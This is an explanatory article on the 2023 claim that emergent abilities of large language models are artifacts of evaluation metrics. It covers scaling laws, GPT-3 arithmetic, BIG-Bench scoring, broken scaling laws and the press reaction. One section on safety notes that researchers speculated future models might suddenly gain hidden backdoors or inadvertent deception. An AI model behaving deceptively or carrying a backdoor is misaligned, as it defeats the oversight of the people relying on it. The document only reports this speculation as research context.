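# The claim that emergent abilities are metric artifacts: its reception, its NeurIPS award and its first author's career

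## Emergent abilities before the critique, 2020 to 2022

Large language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to continue a passage. In the sense that took hold in 2022, an *emergent ability* is one that larger models have and smaller ones lack, so that extrapolating from the smaller models does not predict it. The standard example was adding three-digit numbers. In April 2023, Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University disputed the idea in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (hereafter the mirage paper). They argued, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) restates it, that the choice of evaluation metric might account for the apparent jumps. The paper won one of the two outstanding main-track awards at that year's NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. The critique concerned results from 2020 to 2022, and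 some of the researchers behind those results had already wondered about the metrics.

### Loss and scale

A language model handles text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It predicts them one at a time by assigning a probability to each token in a fixed vocabulary. *Language Model Behavior* (2023) notes that a fixed vocabulary splits large numbers into tokens in unpredictable ways, which is part of the reason early models did poorly on them.

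The usual measure of how well a model predicts is cross-entropy loss. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, averaged over many tokens. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69 and a probability of 0.1 contributes 2.30, so lower is better. Raising the probability of the right token lowers the loss, even if the model would still pick a wrong one.

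In January 2020 Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, showed how regular this quantity is. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, and found that when neither data nor training time was the bottleneck the loss followed a power law:

L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Here N is the number of parameters, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. Doubling N multiplies the loss by about 0.95. Similar formulas held for the amount of training data and for the amount of computation. Researchers call such a fitted formula a scaling law. A developer can train a few small models, fit the curve and estimate the loss of a much bigger one. The comparison works best within a model family, a set of models of different sizes built to the same design.

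### The arithmetic jump

GPT-3 was such a family. For *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) at OpenAI trained models of eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. The loss continued to follow the power law over two more orders of magnitude of computation, with only slight departures.

They also tested the models with *few-shot prompting*, which means putting some worked examples into the input and letting the model continue, with no further training. Ten of the tests were arithmetic, each with 2,000 randomly generated problems such as "What is 48 plus 76?" An answer counted only if it was exactly right. On two-digit addition the eight models, from smallest to largest, scored 2.0, 4.1, 3.5, 4.5, 8.9, 11.9, 55.5 and 100 percent.

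The improvement on three-digit addition looked even more abrupt. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) summarized the GPT-3 results, in which every model below 6 billion parameters scored under 1 percent, the 13-billion model scored 8 percent and the 175-billion model scored 80 percent. The score rose tenfold between the last two models, whereas the loss should fall by about 18 percent if Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law carries over to them.

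To check for memorization, Brown and colleagues searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found 17. The wrong answers often had a forgotten carry, which suggests that the model was attempting the calculation. A less obvious weakness in the evidence is that the GPT-3 family has no model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, so the steep segment of the curve is a straight line drawn between two points. On many other tasks, including a trivia benchmark and most of the word-unscrambling tests, scores climbed fairly smoothly with size.

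### Surprise, breakthroughness and emergence

In February 2022, Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic wrote about the contrast between predictable loss and unpredictable abilities. They added two cases to the arithmetic one. Gopher, a family of models from the laboratory DeepMind, scored under 30 percent on a multiple-choice exam called MMLU at every size below 6 billion parameters, and 60 percent at 280 billion. Guessing gives 25 percent. The second case is more modest. A family of Google models that write computer programs solved 6 percent of problems at 68 billion parameters and 13 percent at 138 billion, after very small gains over the previous hundredfold increase in size.

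Ganguli and colleagues used an analogy to explain how a model's loss can fall smoothly while particular abilities appear abruptly. Daily weather is harder to predict than seasonal averages. Similarly, any one task is a tiny part of everything a model can output, so performance on it may change quickly while overall performance changes slowly. The analogy doesn't explain why addition in particular should improve sharply at one model size and not another, and the researchers said it was not clear to them when or why such jumps happen.

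In June 2022 a large collaboration released BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced suite of more than 200 tasks for language models, described in Srivastava and colleagues' *Beyond the Imitation Game*. They proposed numerical measures for the two shapes of curve, *linearity* for steady improvement and *breakthroughness* for sudden improvement. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) gives the formulas. Line up a family's scores from the smallest model to the largest. Both measures start from the total rise, the highest score minus the lowest (with a minus sign if the lowest comes later), and divide it by a typical step between neighboring sizes:

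- linearity = total rise / square root of the *mean* squared step
- breakthroughness = total rise / square root of the *median* squared step

One or two very large steps raise a mean substantially but barely change a median. In GPT-3's scores for two-digit addition, the total rise is 98 points. Linearity divides this by 23.7, giving about 4.1, while breakthroughness divides it by 3.0, giving about 33. If the same rise had come in seven equal steps, both would be exactly 7. Both formulas take as input the scores from whatever metric the evaluator chose, so scoring the same outputs with a different metric can change the breakthroughness.

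The same month, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) introduced the name that stuck. Its sixteen authors, from Google, DeepMind, Stanford and the University of North Carolina, collected published results under a common definition without training any new models. They called an ability emergent if smaller models do not have it and larger models do. Performance plotted against scale stays near random up to some threshold and then rises well above random, a pattern they compared to a phase transition in physics.

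The definition has two parts that are easily confused. The first is sharpness, meaning that the performance curve is flat and then steep. The second is unpredictability, meaning that nobody could have foreseen the large model's performance from the small models. Wei and colleagues inferred the second from the first, since a flat curve gives no trend to extrapolate. The inference holds for the plotted score, but some other measurement of the same small models might have shown progress. Much of the later dispute is about that possibility.

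Their best example of unpredictability was Word in Context, a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 performed at chance even at 175 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested training a model of comparable size that reads text in both directions. Google then built PaLM without that change, and its largest version, with 540 billion parameters, scored above chance, so the change turned out not to be necessary.

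The category was looser than the phase-transition language suggests. Two of the paper's co-authors sorted BIG-Bench's 210 tasks by hand, reading the performance curves and agreeing on labels, and they acknowledged that any cutoff for "near random" is subjective. They listed 25 tasks as emergent with GPT-3 or with LaMDA, a Google model family. The list includes "modified arithmetic", but they classed "simple arithmetic" as improving smoothly. They dated GPT-3's three-digit addition and subtraction to the 13-billion-parameter model, which got 8 percent of the additions right. The threshold for an ability also varied between models. On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance where larger GPT-3 and LaMDA models had not, perhaps because of better training data.

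### Why safety researchers cared

Ganguli and colleagues concluded from the arithmetic and programming results in 2022 that dangerous abilities could also appear without warning. The known examples were harmless, but a harmful ability might be absent from every smaller model and appear in the next one, in which case studying small models would be falsely reassuring. They also saw that scaling laws create an awkward incentive. Developers can roughly predict the loss from a large training run, which makes it a safer investment, but they can't use the laws to predict what the resulting system will be able to do.

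Wei and colleagues devoted a section to "emergent risks" and listed hidden backdoors, inadvertent deception and the synthesis of harmful content as behaviors that might exist only in future models. They gave no example of such a risk appearing suddenly. The worry in 2022 was an extrapolation from benign tasks, so it was only as strong as the claim that the jumps in performance on those tasks were real and unpredictable.

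### Four ways to score an answer

A jump in a score can come from the model or from how the evaluator measures its output. Four metrics recur in the debate. Suppose a model is asked to add 348 and 276 and writes 634 instead of the correct answer, 624. For simplicity, assume each digit is one token. In a multiple-choice version, the model assigns probabilities of 0.30 to 624, 0.40 to 634, 0.20 to 524 and 0.10 to 614.

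| Metric | Rule | Score here | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact string match | 1 if the whole output equals the target, otherwise 0 | 0 | Nonlinear in the per-token error rate |
| Token edit distance | Number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn the output into the target; lower is better | 1 (replace the 3 with a 2) | Roughly linear in the per-token error rate |
| Multiple choice grade | 1 if the correct option has the highest probability, otherwise 0 | 0 | Discontinuous in the probabilities |
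| Brier score | Squared error between the probabilities and the outcome, here summed over the options; lower is better | 0.49 + 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.70 | Continuous in the probabilities |

A slightly larger model might give the four options probabilities of 0.39, 0.40, 0.15 and 0.06. The Brier score improves from 0.70 to 0.56, but the multiple-choice grade is still 0. If another 0.02 moves from 634 to 624, the correct answer, the Brier score improves only to 0.52, but the grade rises to 1. Brown and colleagues graded GPT-3's arithmetic tests by exact match. For its multiple-choice tests, they compared the probabilities of the options, usually adjusted for length, and counted how often the correct one scored highest.

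### What the early papers said about metrics

Wei and colleagues themselves raised the possibility that the choice of metric explains emergence, citing BIG-Bench. They wrote that using exact string match on long answers "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence", and that the same could hold for arithmetic problems scored without partial credit.

Wei and colleagues also plotted cross-entropy loss next to the usual score for six BIG-Bench tasks that they considered emergent in LaMDA, three in which the model writes an answer and three in which it chooses one. A flat loss where the score was flat would have meant that the small models were not improving, but on all six tasks the loss fell there, so the models were making progress that the score did not measure. Wei and colleagues followed the experimental setup of Srivastava and colleagues' BIG-Bench paper and said that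 their result confirmed its conclusion. Two papers had therefore reported, ten months before the mirage paper, that loss can improve before accuracy does.

Wei and colleagues called the lack of partial credit "at best an incomplete explanation" for emergence. Emergence also appeared on classification tasks, where there is no long answer to get partly right. On three tasks with written answers, they tried every metric that BIG-Bench supplied, including BLEU and ROUGE, which give partial credit for overlapping words, and the jump remained under all of them.

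The first reason is weaker than it looks. A classification score that marks each answer right or wrong has its own threshold, as the example of 624 and 634 shows, and Wei and colleagues' loss curves for the three classification tasks were improving while accuracy was not. The second reason is stronger, but a metric that counts whole words can give little partial credit when the answer is very short. Wei and colleagues left out two tasks, one of them word unscrambling, because word-level credit made no sense for them.

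However, their loss curves were not perfectly smooth. On the three tasks with written answers, the loss curve bent visibly at about the model size where the score began to rise sharply. On the multiple-choice tasks, the average loss at first fell for both right and wrong options, because larger models gave fewer extreme probabilities. At a certain scale the two losses diverged and accuracy rose. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (December 2022) reported similar results for another set of models. It compared 12 linear BIG-Bench tasks with 6 breakthrough tasks and plotted results against perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, on held-out text. On the breakthrough tasks, accuracy rose sharply once perplexity dropped below 8. In the models with 30 and 175 billion parameters, the gap between correct and incorrect options began to widen at the same point,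 so the change was not limited to accuracy.

Wei and colleagues still called the six tasks emergent. They wrote that the loss analysis did not explain why the ordinary scores jumped or allow anyone to predict the scale at which they would jump.

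## The April 2023 paper: how a metric can create a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo posted the mirage paper as a preprint on 28 April 2023 and revised it on 22 May. Schaeffer conceived the project, collected the data and ran the experiments under Koyejo's supervision, and Miranda gave guidance. Ten months earlier, Wei and colleagues had found that a model's loss can improve while its score stays flat, but they could not explain why the score then jumped. The mirage paper offered a simple formula to explain the jump and tested the formula's predictions.

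The claim concerns how a fixed set of model outputs is scored. Suppose a family of models has answered a set of addition problems. Marking each answer right or wrong gives a curve that is flat and then steep, while counting the wrong digits in the same answers gives a gradual curve. Since the answers are the same, the difference in sharpness comes from the scoring. Schaeffer and colleagues attribute the apparent jumps mostly to metrics that distort a model's error rate per token, and partly to tests with too few items to detect small models' occasional successes.

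### From loss to exact match

The derivation starts with a scaling law. Within a model family, let the loss per token fall as a power law in the number of parameters N:

loss = (N / c)^α

Here c is a positive constant and α a negative one, so the loss falls as N grows. Undoing the logarithm in the loss gives p, the probability of the correct token:

p = exp(−loss) = exp(−(N / c)^α)

Now suppose that the answer is L tokens long and that the evaluator scores it by exact string match. If success on one token is independent of success on the others, the probabilities multiply:

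exact match ≈ p^L

Each token is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected token edit distance is about the expected number of wrong tokens:

edit distance ≈ L × (1 − p)

The true distance is slightly higher, because models sometimes write too many or too few tokens.

As an example, take answers of five tokens and a family whose loss halves with every tenfold increase in size:

| Relative size | Loss per token | p | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
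|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.20 | 0.0003 | 4.0 |
| 10 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.018 | 2.8 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.14 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.5 |

The number of wrong tokens falls most between the first and second models, from 4.0 to 2.8, but exact match rises only from 0.03 percent to 1.8 percent. Between the third and fourth models, the number of wrong tokens falls by about 0.7, and exact match rises by 23 percentage points.

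A small test makes the start of the curve look even flatter. The smallest model gets about one answer in 3,000 right, so on a test of 100 items it has a 97 percent chance of scoring zero. An evaluator would need about 9,000 items for a 95 percent chance of seeing even one correct answer. Schaeffer and colleagues call this limit *resolution* and define it as one divided by the number of test items. Resolution was very coarse in some of the published evidence. For example, one of the LaMDA tasks that Wei and colleagues called emergent, on logical arguments, has only 32 items, so a single answer moves the score by 3 points.

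The third factor, according to Schaeffer and colleagues, is that developers train few large models. If nobody had trained the models at relative sizes 100 and 1,000, the plotted scores would be 0, 2 and 61 percent.

Exact match is nonlinear in p, but it has no break. The negative logarithms of the five scores in the table are 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, which again follow a power law. Accurate measurements of the small models' tiny scores would therefore make it possible to extrapolate to the large models. Under this model, the curve is unpredictable only in practice, because the tests are too small to measure those scores accurately.

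### How much the formula can explain

On the usual logarithmic axis for model size, a larger answer length L shifts the curve to the right without changing its steepness. In the example, a model's exact match on five tokens equals the one-token accuracy of a model about 210 times smaller. The steepness depends on α, which sets how fast the loss falls. When the loss halves with each tenfold increase in model size, exact match can rise by at most about 25 percentage points over the same increase.

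GPT-3's score on three-digit addition climbed much faster, from 8 to 80 percent between 13 and 175 billion parameters. The negative logarithms of these scores are 2.53 and 0.22, so by the formula the loss on the digits would have to fall about elevenfold while the model grew about thirteenfold. The scaling law for ordinary text gives a fall of only 18 percent. Giving credit only for complete answers can explain the flat start of the curve, but arithmetic would still have to improve far faster than language modeling in general. Schaeffer and colleagues can accept that, since they require only that the improvement be smooth. The ordinary scaling law is still little help in predicting when a model will learn to add.

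The estimate is rough because p is the probability of sampling the right token from the model's distribution. A model that always picks its most likely token can be right more often than p, and its accuracy can rise abruptly when the right token becomes the most likely one.

The power law is an assumption. Schaeffer and colleagues used it for illustration and said that their argument does not need that particular form. *Agentic Large Language Models* presents the question as contested but still describes the underlying quantities as following a smooth, predictable power law. Such a law is well established for average loss on ordinary text, but for addition problems Schaeffer and colleagues measured accuracy and edit distance and inferred from them that the per-token error rate changes smoothly. Slides from a Stanford seminar, ReFORM Reading Group's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language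 Models a Mirage?* (2026), also note that the whole argument requires an underlying scaling law.

The other assumption is independence, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote is false. They argued that the approximation still produces curves like the published ones. In their appendix, they also assume the same error rate at every position in the answer, which they call empirically false too.

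Assuming that mistakes are independent underestimates exact-match accuracy when they cluster, as they do if some problems are easy for a model and others are far too hard. The third model in the table, with p = 0.67, gets 14 percent of answers completely right if its mistakes are independent. At the other extreme, where every answer is either entirely right or entirely wrong, it gets 67 percent right. The expected number of wrong tokens is 1.6 in both cases, because expected values add up whether or not the mistakes are related. The more a model's mistakes cluster, the closer the exact-match curve comes to the gradual one, and the less of a jump the metric can explain.

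### The threshold in multiple choice

Multiple choice grade, by contrast, has a threshold. Suppose a question has two options and p in the table is the probability each model assigns to the correct one. The five models then get grades of 0, 0, 1, 1 and 1. Their Brier scores, calculated here as the squared difference between 1 and p, fall gradually from 0.64 to 0.30, 0.11, 0.03 and 0.01.

The grade is discontinuous, so no model of intermediate size could get 0.4 on the question. More test data would not help if every question behaved the same way.

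Real questions differ, and if some pass the threshold in small models and others only in large ones, the average grade rises gradually even though the grade on each question jumps. For the whole test to jump, many questions must pass the threshold at about the same model size. In the mirage paper's simple model, they all pass it together because they share one probability. A full explanation of a jump in a real multiple-choice test would also have to include the reason many questions pass the threshold at similar model sizes.

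### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues ran their first experiments on the GPT-3 family, in which researchers had first reported emergent abilities. OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 and InstructGPT, a version trained to follow instructions, so outsiders could collect new answers. In March 2023 four sizes were available, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, with two worked examples in each prompt.

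According to the formula, changing the metric should remove the jump, and the experiment confirmed this. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored the models by accuracy, which here means exact match, the family's performance jumped on both tasks when the answer had four or five digits. When they scored the same answers by token edit distance, performance improved gradually with size. They ran the models at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. At 0 it always picks the most likely token, and at 1 it samples from its own probabilities.

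The metric explanation also predicts that small models should get a few answers completely right. Schaeffer and colleagues generated more test problems to measure accuracy more finely and found that all four models scored above chance on both tasks, even under exact match. As the explanation also predicts, exact-match accuracy fell by a roughly similar factor with each extra digit in the answer, and edit distance rose roughly in proportion to answer length.

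Because the outputs are kept fixed, the comparison is well controlled, and it shows that models were improving even where the exact-match curve was flat. Small models also sometimes succeed, which contradicts the literal definition of an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack, although a model that adds correctly once in a thousand attempts is not useful for arithmetic.

The evidence for smoothness is weaker. The two largest models differ in size by a factor of 26, and Schaeffer and colleagues had no results in between, though GPT-3's original evaluation had included a 13-billion-parameter model there. Four points may fit a smooth curve, but they can't rule out a sharp bend between the two largest models, where the published jump occurred. The mirage paper names sparse sampling of large models as a cause of apparent emergence, but its own test also samples them sparsely.

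Schaeffer and colleagues described the improvement under edit distance as predictable, but they did not run the stronger test of fitting a curve to the three smaller models and using it to forecast the score of the largest. A gradual curve drawn once all the scores are known does not show how accurate that forecast would have been.

### Which metrics show emergence in BIG-Bench

PaLM, Gopher and Chinchilla, three other model families with reported emergent abilities, were private, so Schaeffer and colleagues used published BIG-Bench results for evidence beyond GPT-3. They reasoned that a real change in ability should appear under every reasonable metric, whereas an artifact should appear mainly under nonlinear or discontinuous ones.

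They took the breakthroughness formula from the BIG-Bench paper, renamed it the emergence score, and applied it to combinations of task, metric and model family. Of the 39 preferred metrics in BIG-Bench, at most 5 showed possible emergence. Those 5 included exact string match, multiple choice grade and ROUGE-L-Sum.

Because a high score only suggests emergence, Schaeffer and colleagues also used hand-assigned labels. These came from *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, a blog post by Wei, who was first author on the 2022 emergence paper. The post lists 67 BIG-Bench tasks, 51 subjects from the MMLU exam and 19 other abilities and prompting methods. Schaeffer and colleagues reported that the BIG-Bench cases fell under only 4 of the 39 metrics, and that multiple choice grade and exact string match accounted for more than 92 percent of those cases.

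The 92 percent figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many BIG-Bench tasks use those two metrics, and the mirage paper does not give that number. Wei's list does not include the metrics. Suppose that BIG-Bench has 210 tasks, as in Wei and colleagues' count, and that 62 of the 67 emergent ones use the two metrics. If 105 of all the tasks used them, 59 percent of those tasks would be emergent, compared with 5 percent of the rest. If 193 tasks used them, the published figure would be the same, but the rates would be 32 and 29 percent, and the metric would make almost no difference.

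The count of 5 metrics out of 39 has a similar problem. Some of the other metrics, such as "gender_minority_stereotype_score" and "targets_reached", seem specific to a single task, and a metric used on only one or two tasks has little opportunity to show emergence.

Schaeffer and colleagues had a partial answer. BIG-Bench often scores one task with several metrics, so if emergence appears under one and not the others, the popularity of the metrics can't be the reason. They compared metrics directly for LaMDA, whose outputs BIG-Bench had released. When they took tasks on which LaMDA jumped under multiple choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, the jumps disappeared.

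This is better evidence than the 92 percent because the task and the models stay the same, but it is limited. PaLM accounts for 42 of the 67 BIG-Bench tasks on Wei's list, and nobody outside Google could rescore its answers. The LaMDA test also covered only multiple-choice tasks. It left out tasks with written answers, where Wei and colleagues had seen the loss curve itself bend at about the model size where the score began to rise sharply.

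A smoother score can also improve for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Suppose a model picks between two options at random but assigns each pick a probability of 0.95. Half its picks are right, and its average Brier score is about 0.45, where lower is better. A model that assigns 0.5 to both options is no better at identifying the right one, but it scores 0.25. This may have happened in LaMDA, whose larger models gave less extreme probabilities. Some of the steady improvement in Brier score could therefore come from declining overconfidence, which does not necessarily indicate when the model will start choosing correctly.

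### Partial credit and chance

Wei and colleagues found that some jumps remained under partial credit. The mirage paper responds in its appendix that two of the partial-credit measures, BLEU and ROUGE-L-Sum, are themselves sharp.

BLEU compares runs of one to four words, multiplies the match rates for each length and takes a root, so a zero at any length makes the whole score zero. In the appendix's example, the model's output and the correct answer are both "hello there general", but BLEU gives 0 because neither contains a run of four words. ROUGE-L-Sum finds the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order, and it can combine matches from several reference answers, which favors models that already make few mistakes. In simulations, both measures fell steeply as the error rate per token rose from 0.05 to 0.1.

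So partial credit for words does not guarantee a linear score, and Wei and colleagues' result weakens the metric explanation less than it first appears to. They also saw the jumps under a third measure, BLEURT, which the appendix doesn't analyze.

Schaeffer and colleagues also raised the possibility that some jumps were due to chance. They wrote that BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, with about 40 metrics per task and about 10 model families, for a total of about 10^6 combinations. With so many curves, a few might jump by luck, and researchers had not corrected for this problem, which statisticians call multiple comparisons.

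The published total is about ten times too high, since 220 × 40 × 10 is 88,000. Even 88,000 is too high if most tasks use only a few of the metrics. The concern still holds, because if one curve in a thousand showed a false jump, there would be 88 false jumps. But luck is a different explanation from a distorting metric, and it applies to small, noisy tests. It can't explain GPT-3's 80 percent on three-digit addition, where the sampling error with 2,000 problems is about one point.

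### Producing jumps in vision networks

If metrics can create emergence, researchers should be able to produce it deliberately by choosing the metric. Schaeffer and colleagues tried this with small image networks, where they knew of no reports of abrupt new abilities.

One experiment used autoencoders, networks that compress an image and reconstruct it. As the networks grew, the average squared error of the reconstructions fell smoothly. Schaeffer and colleagues then defined a metric that counts an image as reconstructed only if its error is below a fixed cutoff. For some cutoffs, the score stayed near zero in the smaller networks and rose sharply in larger ones.

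In two other experiments, they made the tests stricter. They trained convolutional networks, a standard design for images, to recognize handwritten digits, and transformers, the design behind most language models, to classify handwritten characters from many alphabets. Accuracy on single images rose with network size as usual. When they gave credit only if a network classified every image in a set correctly, the curves started flat and then rose steeply, like the published language results. For the digits, they used sets of 6, 8 and 10. If errors are independent, a network that classifies 80 percent of single digits correctly gets all ten right in 11 percent of sets, compared with 35 percent for a network at 90 percent and 82 percent for one at 98 percent. Independence is a reasonable assumption here because the digits in a set are separate test images.

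These experiments show that a metric alone can make a gradually improving family of models look emergent. They can't show that a metric caused the apparent emergence in any particular language task, since the researchers chose these metrics to produce the effect.

Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centered AI, said in its article on the paper that vision researchers do not report emergence because they do not use the harsh metrics common in language research. That is only partly right. Ordinary image classification accuracy also gives full credit or none, depending on which label ranks highest. It is discontinuous in the same way as multiple choice grade, yet it rises smoothly in the mirage paper's plots when images are scored one at a time, so a threshold on each item is evidently not enough to make the score on a whole test jump.

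### What the paper claimed and did not claim

The limitations section is narrower than the title. It states that nothing in the paper "should be interpreted as claiming that large language models cannot display emergent abilities", and that the intended message is that some previously claimed abilities appear to be mirages produced by researchers' analyses. The caption of the main figure is less guarded, describing emergent abilities as "created by the researcher's chosen metrics", without the word "some".

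Schaeffer and colleagues also acknowledged that they could not test several models with claimed emergent abilities, because the models were private. They added that the best metric arguably depends on what people want from a model, and that human judgments might themselves have a threshold. They knew of no study that had measured this.

An accountant has little use for a sum with four of its five digits right. If the ability of interest is producing correct sums, exact match measures it, while edit distance only indicates progress toward it. The ReFORM slides similarly note that many capabilities people care about may not be smooth functions of per-token probabilities. A gradual measure can still be valuable as a warning if people can use it to predict when the useful ability will arrive.

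Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in the paper that continuous or linear metrics are probably better for forecasting, but that a researcher who prefers a sharp metric can compensate with a large test set. Schaeffer later recommended continuous metrics whenever possible on his website. In the paper, he and his colleagues also urged developers to release models and their outputs, because the team had been unable to check most of the model families in dispute.

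### Broken scaling laws

Schaeffer and colleagues discussed two other explanations and did not reject either. One, from Eric Michaud and colleagues, is that language data consist of many discrete skills and that larger networks learn more of them. A task that needs several skills would then become possible only once a network is large enough to learn them all.

The other concerns the scaling law. In the mirage model, a single power law is enough to produce an apparent jump. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* that the law itself can change slope. On this view, an emergent ability is real because the model starts improving at a different rate. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that both explanations could be true, with some abilities appearing abruptly and others seeming to jump because of the metric.

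With one break, the proposed law is

y = a + b x^(−c₀) × (1 + (x / d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is a performance measure such as loss or error, and x is the quantity being scaled, such as model size or training data. The constant a is the level that y approaches in the limit, and b sets the overall height of the curve. On logarithmic axes, the curve falls with slope c₀ well below the point d, where the second factor is close to 1, and with slope c₀ + c₁ well above it. The slope changes more abruptly when f is smaller. Each additional break adds another factor of the same kind.

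With enough breaks, this formula can fit any smooth curve, so a good fit alone is weak evidence for it. Caballero and colleagues therefore fitted it to the smaller values of x and checked it against the larger ones. On a collection of published scaling results, it extrapolated most accurately on 75 percent of the language tasks, while none of the four older formulas was best on more than 10 percent.

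They also looked for the point at which prediction fails. They trained a very small transformer on four-digit addition, using training sets of between 144 and 1,008 examples and averaging over more than 1,000 runs at each size. Performance began to improve much faster at around 415 examples. To extrapolate the rest of the curve accurately, they needed results from training sets of at least 720 examples, well past that point. In a simulation with noise removed, they still needed data from 415 examples upward.

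The experiment varied the amount of training data for one tiny model, so its results don't show where a large language model's curve would break. Caballero and colleagues also use "emergent" for any curve with at least one break, even a gentle one, which includes almost every curve in their paper. But a sharp break of this kind could also occur in the loss, and changing from exact match to a continuous metric would not remove it. When they plotted cross-entropy loss for the same addition task against the number of training steps, their fitted curve had two breaks.

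*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, likewise concludes that continuous metrics smooth some jumps but that other discontinuities persist. On forecasting, *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) says that broken scaling laws predict a wide range of curves reasonably well, but that such extrapolations are inherently uncertain. Caballero and colleagues had earlier written that they knew of no way to extrapolate past a sharp break that lies far beyond the available data.

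## From preprint to prize: reactions from April 2023 to early 2024

The idea of emergent abilities was already popular when Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo disputed it in their preprint. Six weeks earlier, Quanta Magazine (2023) had introduced these abilities to general readers, comparing them to flocks of starlings and beating hearts. Deep Ganguli of Anthropic told the magazine that nobody could tell in which applications a capacity for harm would arise, "either smoothly or unpredictably".

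According to Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Schaeffer began to have doubts during a lecture on emergent abilities. He noticed that many of them seemed to appear only when researchers scored the models in certain ways. Miranda told AIhub, a website about AI research, in April 2024 that he remembered a class in which Schaeffer led a long back-and-forth with the professors, whose answers did not satisfy the two of them. Schaeffer and his colleagues planned to keep the finished preprint quiet for a couple of weeks, but word got out, and they announced it with the remark that "the cat is out of the bag".

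### In the press

Stanford HAI published its article on 8 May, ten days after the preprint. More than 1,000 technology leaders had recently signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause on giant AI experiments, partly because of unpredictable models "with emergent capabilities". According to the article, readers could perhaps stop worrying about this. Schaeffer said in the article that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". His claim is stronger than the paper's, which also attributes the mirage to small tests and missing model sizes, and whose limitations section does not rule out real emergent abilities.

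The numbers in the article also differ from those in the published paper. Stanford HAI reported 29 metrics, 25 of which showed no emergence but continuous, linear growth. The NeurIPS version has 39 metrics, with possible emergence under at most 5. The phrase "linear growth" is a bigger problem than the count, because a low emergence score means only that the total rise is not large compared with a typical step between model sizes. A model family that fails a task at every size gets a low score, and so does one whose results rise and fall.

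The article's last claim was that nobody needs to worry about stumbling onto artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Schaeffer was a little more careful, saying that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". Forecasting an ability requires a smooth measure of that particular ability, chosen in advance. In May 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues had smooth measures of addition and multiplication but had not yet used them to forecast anything.

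Other outlets varied in how far they took the claim. TechTalks' *Are the emergent abilities of LLMs like GPT-4 a mirage?* (2023) first said that some abilities might be misunderstood, then that they disappear under the right metrics. The Decoder's *AI's most puzzling aspect has just been challenged* said the abilities may be more mirage than real phenomenon. Vice's headline, *Scary Emergent AI Abilities Are Just a Mirage Produced by Researchers*, had no such hedge. In a joint email to Vice, the three researchers had described the view they were disputing. They wrote that many people imagine that small models cannot add at all and that above some critical size models "immediately and suddenly become capable of doing addition very well". Vice then wrote that they had debunked GPT-3's ability to add. They had disputed only that the ability appeared suddenly, since nobody doubted that the largest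 GPT-3 model could add.

Futurism went furthest, reporting that, according to the Stanford team, the glimmers of AGI in current systems were "all just an illusion". Its examples included a Google executive's claim that the chatbot Bard had learned to translate Bengali without the necessary training. Emergence in that sense means an ability that nobody deliberately taught. A family of models could pick up Bengali unintended and still improve at it gradually with size, so the mirage paper's argument doesn't apply to the Bard claim. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology later published an explainer, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, because confusion over the term had hampered discussions among journalists, researchers and members of Congress.

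In March 2026, the ReFORM Reading Group at Stanford still summed up the three researchers' answer to the question "Is this real?" as "no".

### Wei's defense of exact answers

Wei, first author of the 2022 emergence paper, published the fullest early reply in 2023. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, he restated the critics' objections in what he considered their strongest form and answered them. He thanked Tatsunori Hashimoto, a Stanford professor whom Schaeffer and colleagues had also thanked, for helpful discussions.

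Wei accepted that some tasks which look emergent under exact match improve smoothly under another metric, but he argued that emergence still matters because people often want an exact match. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. While 37 may be closer than −2.591, he thought giving it partial credit would be unhelpful and any rule for doing so would be arbitrary. He added that benchmarks steer research, so they should measure the behavior that matters.

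Token edit distance shows how arbitrary a metric can be. Suppose the right answer is 1000 and each digit is one token. An answer of 999 is off by one but needs four edits, the maximum for an answer of that length, while 9000 is off by 8,000 and needs only one. The metric counts wrong tokens, which is useful for testing a formula about tokens, but it does not measure how close a sum is to the right answer.

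In the AIhub interview, Miranda answered that people do not grade each other by exact match. A high-school student who forgets to carry a one still gets credit, and a teacher would not conclude that the student can't do math. The comparison works if the test is meant to measure what a model has learned, but less well if someone needs the correct total. Examiners also give partial credit for the method, whereas edit distance scores a forgotten carry the same as a random wrong digit in the same place.

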